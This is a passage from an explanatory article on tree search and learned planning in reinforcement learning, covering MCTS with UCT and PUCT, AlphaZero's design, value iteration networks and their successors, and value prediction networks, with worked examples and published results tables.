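# Replacing hand-coded tree search with learned search procedures

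## Tree search and the rules that control it

Tree search is a family of methods that a computer program uses to choose an action by looking ahead. The program starts from the current situation and simulates the actions open to it, then the actions that could follow, building a tree of possible futures. It scores some of the situations it reaches, carries the scores back to the start and picks the action that comes out best. Plaat (2026), in *Learning to Play*, a textbook on game-playing programs, traces the design to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing. Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, used tree search. AlphaGo, DeepMind's program that beat the Go professional Lee Sedol in 2016, used a newer kind of tree search.

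No program can explore the whole tree. With 30 moves to choose from at every turn, there are 729 million different sequences of six moves. A search therefore needs rules that determine which sequences to examine, how to combine their scores and when to stop. For decades people wrote these rules by hand and adjusted them to each game. From 2016 on, researchers built neural networks that contain a search, or something close to one, and trained parts of it from data. The main examples are value iteration networks, value prediction networks, TreeQN with its variant ATreeC, and MCTSnet. Most of them learn a model, a network that predicts what an action will lead to, and search it with rules their designers fixed. MCTSnet is the exception because its training also adjusts the rules. Explaining this difference requires some terms from reinforcement learning, the study of programs that learn to act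 from rewards.

### States, values and the Bellman equation

Researchers usually describe a planning task as a Markov decision process. At each step the program, or agent, is in a state s and takes an action a. The environment then moves to a new state s′ and returns a reward r, a number that may be zero or negative. "Markov" means that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there. In chess the state is the position, an action is a legal move, and the only rewards come at the end: +1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss.

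In many tasks later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that a run of rewards r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on adds up to a total, the return, of

r₁ + γ r₂ + γ² r₃ + …

Board-game programs generally set γ to 1, because only the result matters.

A policy π gives an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The value V^π(s) is the return an agent can expect if it follows π from state s. The Q-value Q^π(s,a) is the return it can expect if it takes action a in state s and follows π afterwards. An agent that had the Q-values of the best possible policy could choose the action with the highest Q-value in each state without looking ahead. Nobody knows these values for a game like chess, so a program has to estimate them for the current position.

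What makes the estimation manageable is that the values of neighbouring states constrain one another. The Bellman equation, named after the mathematician Richard Bellman, states the constraint:

V^π(s) = R(s, π(s)) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V^π(s′)

R is the expected immediate reward, P is the probability of landing in s′, and the sum runs over all possible next states. The value of a state is the reward for the next step plus the discounted average value of wherever that step leads. For the best possible policy the same relation holds with a maximum over actions in it:

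V(s) = max over a of [ R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s,a) V(s′) ]

The expression in brackets is the Q-value of action a.

Value iteration turns this last equation into a procedure. It starts with arbitrary values, computes the right-hand side for every state, stores the results as the new values, and repeats until they stop changing. For example, a corridor might have five cells, with a goal at the right-hand end, a reward of 1 for stepping into the goal, γ = 0.9, and initial values of zero. After one sweep, the cell next to the goal has value 1 and the others still have 0. The second, third and fourth sweeps give the next three cells to the left values of 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729 in turn. Information about the reward travels one cell per sweep, so a longer corridor needs more sweeps.

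The procedure converges to the optimal values, but Plaat points out that it does so by working through essentially the entire state space. This is impractical for chess, and unnecessary, since a player only needs a good move in the current position. Silver and Barreto (2022), in *Simulation-based search*, build their account of planning on this observation. They treat planning algorithms as a series of small updates, some of which improve the value estimates and some the policy. As long as every state and action keeps being updated, the values converge to the optimal ones in any order. The order determines how long that takes, and they call the method of choosing it search control. A program that only needs a move for the current state can restrict itself to states reachable from there, which in a chess endgame are a tiny fraction of all positions, and can spend most of its effort on the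 more likely ones.

### Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is the most widely used way of doing this. It grows a tree from the current state, the root, by running many simulations one after another. Each node in the tree represents a state. *Learning to Search with MCTSnets* (Guez, Weber and colleagues, 2018) describes the version that uses a value network, a neural network trained to estimate how good a state is. Each simulation in this version has four stages.

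The simulation begins with selection. Starting at the root, it follows one action after another down through the existing tree. At each node a selection rule picks the action from a few stored statistics: N(s), the number of visits to the node so far; N(s,a), the number of times the search has taken action a there; and Q(s,a), the average result of doing so. This goes on until the simulation reaches a leaf, a state the search has not visited before. Expansion adds that state to the tree. Evaluation then gives it a score, V, from the value network. (Earlier programs had no such network. They played the game to its end with random moves and used the result.) In the last stage, backup, the search returns along the path it came by. At each node it adds the rewards collected from there onward to the discounted score of the leaf, which gives a return R, and moves the stored average towards it:

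Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + (R − Q(s,a)) / (N(s,a) + 1)

This is an ordinary running mean. The visit counts go up by one and the next simulation starts from the root. When the budget runs out, the program plays the root action with the most visits. It could play the one with the highest average, but that average may come from only a few simulations, whereas an action collects many visits only by doing well repeatedly.

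Everything depends on selection. A rule that always took the highest average would lock on to whichever action happened to do well early, and a rule that spread its visits evenly would waste most of them. In 2006 Kocsis and Szepesvári, in *Bandit based Monte-Carlo Planning*, treated each node as a row of slot machines with unknown payouts, a problem for which statisticians already had good strategies. Their rule, UCT (upper confidence bounds applied to trees), takes the action with the highest value of

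Q(s,a) + c · sqrt( ln N(s) / N(s,a) )

The added term is a bonus for uncertainty. It shrinks as the search visits an action and grows slowly as the search visits other actions instead. The constant c sets the weight of the bonus. The formula would divide by zero for an unvisited action, so implementations try each action once before applying it.

Suppose a node has 12 visits, split between two children, and c = 1. The first child has an average of 0.6 after 10 visits, so its score is 0.6 + sqrt(ln 12 / 10), or about 1.10. The second has an average of 0.5 after 2 visits, so its score is 0.5 + sqrt(ln 12 / 2), or about 1.61. The search takes the second child, although its average is lower. If that simulation returns 0.3, the second child's average falls to 0.43 and its score to 1.36, which is still the higher score. After two more results of 0.3, its score is 1.116 and the first child's is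 1.120, so the search goes back to the first child. With c = 0.1, the opening scores would have been 0.65 and 0.61, and the search would have stayed with the first child from the beginning.

Kocsis and Szepesvári proved that for tasks of limited length, the probability of choosing a wrong action at the root falls to zero as the number of simulations grows. They also tested UCT on artificial game trees against alpha-beta, the standard method of chess programs, which examines every move except those it can prove irrelevant. UCT settled on the correct move after looking at about as many final positions as alpha-beta did. But the proof concerns the long run, and a few hundred simulations are far too few to rely on it. In that range the details of the rule matter, and people have set them by trial and error. Kocsis and Szepesvári made the bonus vary with depth in the tree in their game-tree experiments.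 Plaat reports experiments by Kuipers and colleagues that used MCTS to find ways to compute a large polynomial with less computation. With 300 node expansions the best value of the constant c was about 0.4, while with 3,000 it lay anywhere between 0.7 and 1.2. The best constant therefore depends on the number of expansions as well as on the problem.

Many later programs use a different rule, PUCT, which brings in a policy prior P(s,a), a trained network's first guess at how good each action is. In its simple form it takes the action with the highest

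Q(s,a) + c · P(s,a) · sqrt( N(s) ) / ( 1 + N(s,a) )

At a node with 12 visits, PUCT gives an untried move a bonus of 1.73c if its prior is 0.5 but only 0.03c if its prior is 0.01, so the search may never try moves that the network gives a low prior.

### Five parts that a designer can fix or train

A tree search can be divided into five parts, and a system described as "learning to search" may have learned any of them. The table lists each part with the choice made in AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that mastered chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

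| Part | What it settles | In AlphaZero |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Which state and reward follow an action | The rules of the game, programmed in |
| Leaf evaluation | How good a newly reached state is | A trained value network |
| Selection and expansion rule | Which node to visit and which to add | A hand-written PUCT formula that uses a trained policy prior |
| Backup rule | How results below a node change its stored value | A hand-written average |
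| Stopping rule | When to stop searching and act | A fixed budget of simulations or time |

The model and the leaf evaluation contain knowledge about the task. The other three parts make up search control. The term is somewhat broader here than in Silver and Barreto, because it covers how the search combines results and when it ends, as well as the order in which it visits nodes.

The backup rule can use the maximum instead of the average. If one reply to a move leads to a position worth 0.9 and another to a position worth 0.1, a player who is free to choose between them should value the move at 0.9, but an average over equal visits gives 0.5. Averaging still works in MCTS because selection gradually sends most visits to the better reply. The maximum is less reliable when the estimates are noisy, since the largest of several noisy numbers is often large by luck. When Kocsis and Szepesvári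 put best-value backups into a plain Monte Carlo search, which samples moves evenly, it chose the wrong move more often than the same search with averages.

AlphaZero shows how well a program can play when only its knowledge of the game is trained. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) trained one network per game to output both the value of a position and a probability for each move. AlphaZero lost none of 100 chess games against Stockfish, then a champion engine with an evaluation function refined by hand, while examining 80,000 positions per second to Stockfish's 70 million. The two ran on different hardware, so these figures compare selectivity, not total computation. AlphaZero's search settings were the same for all three games, except for the scale of the random noise used to maintain exploration.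 *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) carries these settings over to board games in AlphaZero's successor, MuZero, and lists values that were not learned in training: 800 simulations per search, and constants of 1.25 and 19,652 in the PUCT formula. Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues (2026) observe in *Finding the Time to Think* that a fixed budget has remained normal in programs descended from AlphaZero.

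The policy prior fits the division least well. It makes sense to count it as knowledge that feeds a hand-written rule, because it rates moves from the position alone, without using what the search has found so far, and the formula that weighs it against values and visit counts is the same at every node. But the prior is a trained network that strongly influences where the search goes, so one could argue that AlphaZero has learned part of its control. Tuned constants are another borderline case. For AlphaGo Zero, the Go program that preceded AlphaZero, the developers chose the search settings with an automatic optimiser, which adjusts a few numbers in a rule without changing its form. Learning the control in a fuller sense means replacing the formula with a trained function that can respond differently at different nodes.

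Researchers tried to improve search automatically long before these networks existed. Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 learned an evaluation function suited to the search that would use it, but the search itself stayed fixed. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, worked on controlling the search instead and treated each step of computation as a choice with an estimated benefit. Their program for the board game Othello soundly beat an alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function while expanding significantly fewer nodes, so the gain must have come from control. To value each computation, they had to assume that the program would act immediately afterwards, a simplification they showed to be untenable in general. Kocsis, Szepesvári and Winands (2005), in *RSPSA*, tuned various kinds of parameters in programs for poker and the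 board game Lines of Action. By their account, automatic tuning had until then succeeded only for certain components, such as evaluation functions. Guez and colleagues note that this tuning still did not give fine-grained control over individual search decisions.

### Sokoban and two ways of training

Guez and colleagues tested MCTSnet on the puzzle Sokoban, which other researchers have also used to study planning in neural networks. The player moves a figure around a walled grid and has to get every box onto a target square. Walking into a box pushes it one square if the square beyond it is free. The figure cannot pull a box or push two at once, so some mistakes cannot be undone. A box in a corner can never leave it, and a box against an outer wall can only slide along that wall, so the level is lost if no target lies there.

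These rules make the puzzle a good test of look-ahead. A fatal push changes a single square and may look like progress, and its effect may become clear only many moves later, when the last box is blocked. Guez and colleagues used levels of 10 by 10 squares with four boxes, and solutions in their training data took about 60 steps on average. With four directions to choose from at each step, there are about 10^36 sequences of that length. The game is easy to simulate exactly, so researchers can give a search a perfect model and study the rest of the search separately. A program can also generate as many new levels as needed, so a network cannot succeed by memorising solutions. The usual measure is the share of unseen levels that the agent solves.

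Researchers train such systems in two ways. In imitation learning, also called supervised learning, each training example pairs a state s with the action a* that a competent teacher took there. The teacher may be a person or a slower program. Training makes the teacher's action more probable, usually by minimising −log p(a* | s), where p(a* | s) is the probability the network gives to that action in state s. Learning tends to be stable because every example contains a clear answer. However, the method requires a teacher that can already do the task, and the network copies the teacher's errors along with its good moves.

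Reinforcement learning needs no teacher. The agent acts and collects rewards, and training makes the actions that led to higher returns more likely. In principle, the agent can discover better behaviour than any available example. But rewards are a much weaker signal than a teacher's examples. An agent that solves a Sokoban level after 60 moves learns that the whole sequence worked but not which moves mattered, and an agent that never solves a level may learn very little. Reinforcement learning therefore usually needs far more experience than imitation to reach the same result, which makes their solve rates hard to compare directly.

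AlphaZero mixes the two. For each position in its games against itself, training minimises

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a)

plus a small penalty on large network weights. Here v is the network's value estimate, z is the result of the game, p(a) is the probability the network gives to move a, and π(a) is the probability that the search gave it on the basis of visit counts. The squared term fits the value estimate to actual results, as in reinforcement learning. The remaining term is imitation with the program's own search as the teacher: MCTS looks ahead and arrives at better move probabilities than the network's first guess, and the network learns to produce them without looking ahead. The next search then starts from a better guess, while its selection, backup and stopping rules stay as they were.

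## Value iteration networks: learned rewards, fixed planning

AlphaZero looks ahead using game rules supplied by its programmers, whereas a value iteration network (VIN) has to learn the model it plans with from examples. Reactive networks, which map an observation to an action with no part designed for look-ahead, can learn to cross their training maps and still fail on a new one. To address this weakness, Tamar, Wu and colleagues (2016), in *Value Iteration Networks*, built a planning procedure into the VIN so that it would produce a new plan for a new map.

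A value iteration network plans by value iteration, which repeatedly updates the value of every state. To do this, it constructs a small Markov decision process from its input, such as an image of a grid with obstacles and a goal. The designer chooses the states and actions of this process, typically with one state per map cell. The network learns the rewards and transitions during training, and these need not match those of the real task as long as the resulting plan helps the network choose good actions.

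### Value iteration as a convolution

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, called a kernel, across an image and computes a weighted sum of the numbers under it at each position. Value iteration on a map has the same form because a move leads only to a neighbouring cell, so the Q-value of a move is a weighted sum over a small neighbourhood.

A VIN first uses an ordinary convolutional network to turn the image into a reward map R, with one number per cell. The next layer has a pair of 3 × 3 kernels for each action a and computes

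Q(a,i,j) = Σ [ W^R(a,m,n) R(i+m, j+n) + W^V(a,m,n) V(i+m, j+n) ]

The sum runs over the cell (i,j) and its eight neighbours, and the values V start at zero. The kernels W^R and W^V are the learned transitions. In exact value iteration, the weights in W^V would be the probabilities of landing in each neighbouring cell, multiplied by the discount factor. Each action has its own output map, or channel, and the network then takes the maximum over these channels:

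V(i,j) = max over a of Q(a,i,j)

The network feeds the new values back into the convolution and repeats both operations K times with the same weights. An attention step then selects the values relevant to the current decision. On a grid, these are the Q-values of the agent's cell, and a last layer converts them into probabilities for the real moves. Errors in these probabilities can propagate back through every operation, so end-to-end training can adjust the reward map and the kernels without anyone specifying their contents.

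The five-cell corridor from the explanation of value iteration also shows why the number of repetitions matters in a VIN. The reward map has a 1 at the goal, cell 5, and 0 elsewhere, and the discount factor is again 0.9. The kernels for moving right read the cell to the right, with weight 1 for its reward and 0.9 for its value. The kernels for moving left do the same on the other side, and everything beyond the ends counts as 0. The values develop as follows:

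| Repetition | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 (goal) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 1.81 | 0.9 |
| 4 | 0.73 | 0.81 | 1.63 | 1.81 | 1.63 |

In the second repetition, moving right from cell 3 scores 0 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and moving left scores 0, so the cell's value becomes 0.9. As before, the goal's influence moves one cell per repetition. (Values near the goal keep rising because these kernels don't end the episode there, so the agent can step off the goal and back on to collect the reward again.) An agent in cell 1 is four steps from the goal. With K = 3, both of its moves score 0, so the scores don't favor either one. With K = 4, moving right scores 0.73 and moving left still scores 0.

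In general, a goal L steps away needs at least L repetitions. Tamar and colleagues set K to 10, 20 and 36 for grids of 8 × 8, 16 × 16 and 28 × 28 cells. Their agent could move diagonally, so crossing the largest grid from corner to corner takes 27 moves without obstacles, and 36 repetitions leave some room for detours. They also tried planning on a half-resolution copy of the map first and passing the result to the full-resolution planner. This reduced K on the largest grid from 36 to 16 and raised the success rate from 97% to 98.1%.

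A VIN learns the model (the rewards and transitions of the invented problem), but its search control is fixed. Each repetition updates every cell, the backup always takes a maximum, and the computation always stops after K repetitions. This is not tree search, because there is no root and no rule that picks a node to explore. On a 28 × 28 grid, the network updates all 784 cells 36 times, including cells that no sensible route would cross, but this one computation gives values for every position on the map. Updating every cell is practical only because the invented problem is so small. In Sokoban, by contrast, the state includes the positions of the boxes, so a level with 64 open squares and four boxes has about 38 million states.

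### Comparison with reactive networks

For the main test, Tamar and colleagues generated 5,000 random grids per size, with seven shortest paths on each, and trained the networks to imitate the moves along those paths. They then tested the networks on new grids, counting a run as a success if it reached the goal without hitting an obstacle. The comparison included an ordinary convolutional network with five convolution layers and a "fully convolutional" network, whose first layer has kernels large enough to span the whole map.

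| Grid | VIN | Convolutional network | Fully convolutional network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 × 8 | 99.6% | 97.9% | 97.3% |
| 16 × 16 | 99.3% | 87.6% | 88.3% |
| 28 × 28 | 97% | 74.2% | 76.6% |

The VIN's advantage grows with map size, as expected if it plans and the other networks rely more on local patterns. The error rates on single moves also fit this explanation. On the largest grid, the fully convolutional network disagreed with the teacher on 9% of moves and the VIN on 11%, yet the VIN reached the goal far more often. Many disagreements do no harm because a grid often has several equally short routes. Tamar and colleagues conclude that the VIN's errors fall on less important parts of the route, whereas the reactive networks learn the easy moves but fail on the task as a whole.

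The VIN also outperformed a convolutional network when both learned by reinforcement instead of from a teacher. On 16 × 16 maps, the VIN solved 82.5% of the test maps and the convolutional network solved 33.1%, despite having twice as many training iterations. The design also worked when the grid only approximated the task. In one experiment, the agent had to push a particle with mass and momentum past obstacles. The VIN planned on a coarse 16 × 16 grid while another part of the network chose the forces. On new layouts, the particle ended an average distance of 0.35 from the target, compared with 0.59 for a convolutional network.

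A VIN is also much deeper than the reactive networks in these tests, so depth alone might explain its advantage. To check this, Tamar and colleagues "untied" the weights on the 16 × 16 grid, giving each of the 20 repetitions its own kernels. The untied network could represent everything the VIN could, but it had many more weights to learn. It succeeded 95.6% of the time, against 99.3% for the VIN. With a fifth of the training data, the gap widened, with success rates of 91.9% and 98.2%. Sharing weights across repetitions therefore helps, especially when data are scarce. But the untied network still beat the ordinary convolutional network's 87.6%, so weight sharing accounts for only part of the gain.

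The evidence outside navigation is weaker. In the WebNav task, an agent follows links through a website to find the page that a short text comes from. Tamar and colleagues tested a VIN on a simplified Wikipedia with more than 6,000 pages. It planned on a graph of the top two levels of categories, which covered less than 3% of the site. The links fixed the transitions, so the network learned only the rewards and how to relate pages to the graph. Starting from a random page, the VIN succeeded on 346 of 4,000 queries and a reactive network on 304. Starting from the root page, they succeeded on 1,030 and 1,025 of 2,000. Tamar and colleagues attribute the difference between the two settings to the site's structure, because from the root each page's text already indicates the right branch, whereas an agent that starts elsewhere may first have to go back up. That is plausible, but the gain from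 random pages is only about one percentage point. On the full Wikipedia, the VIN's first choice of link was right slightly more often than the reactive network's, but its top four choices included the right link slightly less often.

### How the reward map makes up for the kernels

Tamar and colleagues also plotted what a trained VIN had learned for a sample grid. The reward map was strongly negative at obstacles, strongly positive at the goal and slightly negative everywhere else. The value map peaked at the goal and rose towards it around the obstacles. Nobody had programmed the network to mark obstacles or penalize each step slightly, so the plots are good evidence that training had produced something close to a sensible planning problem.

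The reward map has to encode more than it would in exact value iteration, because the kernels are the same for every cell and every map. Moving right into open space and moving right into a wall use the same weights, so the kernels cannot represent that a wall blocks movement. The network has to assign low rewards to walls instead.

Nardelli, Synnaeve and colleagues (2018) point out in *Value Propagation Networks* that this substitute fails on larger maps. Suppose the learned map gives a penalty of 0.01 for entering an open cell and 1 for entering a wall, with no discounting. A detour of 50 extra steps around a wall adds a penalty of 0.5, so the plan goes around. A detour of 150 extra steps adds 1.5, so the best plan according to the learned map goes through the wall. Training on maps of one size can make the wall penalty large enough for the longest detour on those maps, but the same penalty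 may be too small on a bigger map.

The problem also appears without a change of size. In *Towards real-world navigation with deep differentiable planners*, Ishida and Henriques (2021) found that learned penalties were too weak to guarantee routes without collisions. In *Spatial Reasoning and Planning for Deep Embodied Agents* (Ishida, 2024), an Oxford thesis, a VIN trained on 4,000 mazes scored at least one collision as high as or higher than a legal move in 24.6% of states. This measure is stricter than the collision rate because an agent makes only its top-scoring move. The agent also got stuck at false peaks in the value map, where every neighbouring cell had a lower value. Ishida and Henriques's network, CALVIN, has a separate component that predicts which moves are possible in each cell and removes the others from the calculation. CALVIN misranked moves in 1.6% of states.

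### Does value iteration explain the gain?

The comparisons with reactive networks show that the VIN's structure helps, but that structure has several parts. In *Gated Path Planning Networks*, Lee, Parisotto and colleagues (2018) asked whether the part that imitates value iteration was necessary. They noted that a VIN is a recurrent network, meaning that it repeatedly applies the same update to its internal state. Its state is a single number per cell, and its unusual update takes a weighted sum and then a maximum over actions. They replaced this update with a long short-term memory (LSTM), a standard recurrent unit with learned gates that control what it keeps and overwrites. The resulting gated path planning network (GPPN) still passes information between nearby cells and repeats one update K times, but each cell now holds a vector with no prescribed meaning, so the network need not compute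 values.

Lee and colleagues trained the VIN and the GPPN to imitate optimal moves on 15 × 15 mazes, giving the VIN more channels so that both networks had roughly the same number of weights. With four directions of movement, the GPPN found a shortest path from 99.2% of starting cells and the VIN from 93.9%. The GPPN reached 95% on validation mazes after five passes through the training data, a level the VIN never reached. The GPPN's results also varied less between training runs.

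In this test, Lee and colleagues found that the GPPN's lead over the VIN grew from 5.3 to 7.5 percentage points when the networks were trained on 10,000 mazes instead of 25,000. If the VIN's value-iteration structure supplied useful prior knowledge, the lead should have shrunk, because prior knowledge helps most when examples are few. But for a simulated robot that could only drive forward or turn, the VIN did nearly as well as the GPPN at every data size, and the gap was smallest with the least data.

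Lee and colleagues also ran exact value iteration on the true mazes for 20 sweeps. It found shortest paths from 94.2% of cells with four-way movement, presumably because the remaining cells were too far from the goal. For the robot that had to turn, it scored 85.1%. A VIN with the same number of repetitions scored 97.8%, so it had learned a more effective procedure for 20 repetitions than the algorithm it was supposed to imitate. A likely reason is that each turn uses up one sweep of exact value iteration, whereas the VIN's kernels carry information one cell further in every repetition, whichever way the robot faces.

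These results make it unlikely that the VIN outperforms reactive networks because it takes a maximum over actions or performs value iteration in a strict sense. The VIN and the GPPN share a simpler feature, a local update repeated with the same weights until information has crossed the map, and the untied-weights test also points to this feature. But Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the VIN's structure may be helpful and that difficulties in training may hide the benefit. They tried to make the VIN more faithful to value iteration by predicting separate kernels for each cell from the map. This "Hyper-VIN" could represent the exact algorithm, but with four-way movement it found shortest paths from only 75.1% of cells on average, compared with 85.8% for a VIN of the same reduced size, and its results varied widely between runs.

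Value propagation networks support this alternative explanation. Nardelli and colleagues also let transitions depend on the map, but with far fewer numbers to predict. In their simplest version, MVProp, a convolutional network gives each cell a reward r and a propagation factor p, both between 0 and 1. The update is

V(cell) ← max( V(cell), max over neighbours of [ r + p · (V(neighbour) − r) ] )

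For an open cell with r = 0 and p = 0.9, the new value is 0.9 times that of its best neighbour, as in the corridor. A wall has p close to 0, so almost no value passes through it, however long the detour. This scheme has no negative rewards, which rules out the faulty substitute. A less restricted version, VProp, uses the same kind of propagation factor but allows negative rewards.

Nardelli and colleagues trained all three designs by reinforcement learning. On the 16 × 16 maps of Tamar and colleagues, the VIN reached the goal in 63.6% of cases on average, VProp in 94.4% and MVProp in 100%. On 64 × 64 maps the figures were 4.0%, 53.2% and 100%. So a network that follows value iteration more closely than a VIN can be far more reliable if it has little to learn. However, MVProp relies on a stronger assumption by the designer, that every action moves the agent into a neighbouring cell with certainty.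 The experiments did not include a GPPN, so they do not show which approach is better.

### Thousands of repetitions

Long routes need many repetitions, which make the network deep, and deep networks are hard to train because the error signal tends to fade or explode as it passes back through the layers. Each repetition also adds to the computation needed for training. Zhao, Xu and Wong (2022), in *Scaling up and Stabilizing Differentiable Planning with Implicit Differentiation*, avoided this extra computation by using the fact that the values satisfy the Bellman equation once they stop changing. They calculated from that equation how the values would respond to a change in the weights, so training does not have to retrace every repetition, and the backward pass takes the same amount of computation however long the planning takes.

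*Scaling Value Iteration Networks to 5000 Layers for Extreme Long-Term Planning* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) kept the ordinary training method and changed the network. Its dynamic transition VIN (DT-VIN) computes a kernel for each cell from the surrounding 3 × 3 patch of the map, as the Hyper-VIN had tried to do. This takes only 324 weights, against 36 for fixed kernels with the same four actions. The DT-VIN also forces each kernel's weights to be positive and add up to 1, like probabilities. Without this constraint, training failed on every task, which suggests that the Hyper-VIN's poor results came from its training and not from map-dependent transitions.

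DT-VIN also changes the error signal. If the shortest path in a training maze has l steps, training checks the network's answer after every tenth repetition from l onwards, in addition to the final answer. It does not check earlier because, as the corridor example shows, information about the goal has not yet reached the agent. When Wang and colleagues checked every repetition regardless of l, the results were worse than with no intermediate checks.

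They compared DT-VIN with a VIN, a GPPN and a network with up to 300 layers that some of the same researchers had introduced in *Highway Value Iteration Networks* (2024). That network uses shortcut connections and gates to preserve the error signal. The success rates, grouped by the length of the shortest path, were:

| Maze and path length | VIN | GPPN | Highway VIN | DT-VIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
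| 35 × 35, up to 100 steps | 68.4% | 95.7% | 90.7% | 100% |
| 35 × 35, 100–200 steps | 0% | 0.4% | 65.5% | 99.99% |
| 35 × 35, 200–300 steps | 0% | 0% | 54.4% | 99.8% |
| 100 × 100, up to 600 steps | 45.1% | 75.7% | 69.1% | 99.98% |
| 100 × 100, 600–1,200 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 99.6% |
| 100 × 100, 1,200–1,800 steps | 0% | 0% | 0% | 88.7% |

The GPPN again beat the VIN on short routes but failed almost completely on long ones. Memory limits kept it to 600 repetitions on the largest mazes, but 600 were more than enough to cover the distance on the 35 × 35 mazes. A structure closer to value iteration seems to matter more as routes get longer. The comparison is somewhat uneven because DT-VIN's training used the length of each shortest path and the GPPN's did not. That length is easy to obtain for a maze with a known solution but harder in a general reinforcement learning task, where the agent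 would have to estimate it. Wang and colleagues (2025) also tested DT-VIN on continuous control and lunar rover navigation in the final version of the paper.

All these mazes give the planner a complete map and the agent's exact position. *Information-Based Value Iteration Networks for Decision Making Under Uncertainty* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) extended the design to agents that are unsure where they are or where the goal is. The network, VI2N, runs ordinary value iteration and then a similar procedure over pairs of states, where each pair represents uncertainty between the two. If the agent's observations would distinguish the two states, the pair starts with the average of their values. Otherwise it starts with the lowest possible reward, so the plan favours routes to places where the agent can find out which state it is in. VI2N outperformed QMDP-Net, an earlier network that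 plans as if all uncertainty will vanish after one step, and it produced maps that mark informative places as well as rewarding ones. The calculation still covers every state and every pair, and a grid of 100 cells has 4,950 pairs. Chen and colleagues reduce this number where part of the state is visible, because the agent can already distinguish states that differ in that part.

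## Value prediction networks and models trained only to predict value

A value iteration network needs a planning problem small enough for it to update every state, which rules out Sokoban and most video games. *Value Prediction Network* (Oh, Singh and Lee, 2017) removed this requirement by searching forward from the current state, as a chess program does. Its value prediction network (VPN) still has to learn its own model, but the model predicts only the rewards and values that a planner needs to compare actions, not what the agent will see. In a video game with a moving background, for instance, a network that predicts the next image uses much of its capacity on scenery that has no effect on the score.

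### Four modules and a hand-written search

The VPN chooses among options, which are actions that can last several time steps, such as walking to the next junction. An option that lasts k steps shrinks the value of everything after it by a factor of γ^k, so the network has to predict this discount along with the reward. It has four modules:

- The encoding module turns an observation into an abstract state s, which is a vector of numbers.
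- The transition module takes an abstract state and an option o and outputs the next abstract state s′.
- The outcome module takes the same inputs and outputs the option's reward r and its discount γ.
- The value module outputs the value V(s) of an abstract state.

Only the encoding module receives real observations. The transition module can take its own output as input, so the network can simulate a long sequence of options from a single observation. An abstract state does not have to resemble the true state of the environment.

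The planning routine computes a score Q_d(s,o) for each option, where d is the planning depth. It first simulates the option, which gives r, γ, s′ and V(s′). If d is 1, the score is r + γV(s′) and the routine ends there. For a larger d, it ranks the options available in s′ by their one-step scores, keeps the b best and scores each of these in the same way at depth d − 1. This is the expansion. The backup then combines the best of those scores with the value module's direct estimate:

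V_d(s′) = (1/d) · V(s′) + ((d − 1)/d) · max over o′ of Q_(d−1)(s′,o′)

Q_d(s,o) = r + γ · V_d(s′)

For example, suppose an agent can go left or right, every discount is 0.9 and the planning depth is 2. Going left earns nothing and leads to a state with an estimated value of 2. From there, the best next option also earns nothing and leads to a state worth 1, so that option's one-step score is 0.9. Going right earns 1 and leads to a state with an estimated value of 0.5. From there, the best next option earns 2 and leads to a state worth 1, so that option's one-step score is 2 + 0.9 × 1 = 2.9.

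| First option | r | V(s′) | Q₁ | Best Q₁ from s′ | V₂(s′) | Q₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 0 | 2.0 | 1.80 | 0.9 | 1.45 | 1.31 |
| Right | 1 | 0.5 | 1.45 | 2.9 | 1.70 | 2.53 |

The agent goes left when it plans to depth 1 and right when it plans to depth 2. The final score of 2.53 for going right is the average of two estimates of its return: 1.45, which uses the value module after one option, and 1 + 0.9 × 2.9 = 3.61, which uses it after two. At depth d, the formula averages d such estimates along the best path, with equal weights.

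Oh and colleagues wrote the expansion and backup formulas by hand and chose the branching factor b and depth d in advance. Training changes only the modules. The trained values influence where the search goes, as AlphaZero's policy prior does, because a fixed rule keeps the b options with the highest estimated values. In most of the experiments, the search kept four options at each of the first three levels and one after that. A search five options deep therefore followed 64 sequences instead of the 1,024 it would have followed with four options at every level.

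The network learns from its own experience while it acts on these plans. Training replays the options the agent actually took, makes predictions up to k options ahead and minimises the sum of

(R − v)² + (r − r̂)² + (n − n̂)²

over all of them. Here v, r̂ and n̂ are the predicted value, reward and duration of an option, and r and n are the real reward and duration. R is the return the agent received over the next few options plus the planner's own score for the state it reached. Better planning thus also produces better training targets. No term compares a predicted abstract state with the encoding of what the agent saw next.

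### The Collect experiment

Oh and colleagues tested the VPN in Collect, a small maze with a new layout in every episode. The agent has 20 steps to pick up goals, each worth 2 points, and loses 0.2 points per step. An option moves it in one direction to the next junction or the end of the corridor. Going to the nearest goal each time works reasonably well, but the best route may begin with a goal further away. In a stochastic version, each goal moves one cell with probability 0.3 at every step, and options sometimes repeat.

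VPN(5) plans five options deep. VPN(1) has the same modules but looks only one option ahead. OPN(5), an observation prediction network, also plans five options deep, but it predicts each future observation and then evaluates it. The deep Q-network (DQN) is a reactive network that outputs Q-values directly. The table gives their average rewards, with a program that always heads for the nearest goal as a baseline. The middle columns are for deterministic mazes of a kind that did not occur in training.

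| Agent | Deterministic | Fewer goals | More walls | Stochastic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest goal | 8.61 | 5.13 | 7.79 | 7.58 |
| DQN | 8.66 | 4.57 | 7.08 | 7.85 |
| VPN(1) | 8.94 | 4.92 | 7.64 | 7.84 |
| OPN(5) | 9.30 | 5.45 | 8.36 | 7.55 |
| VPN(5) | 9.29 | 5.43 | 8.31 | 8.11 |

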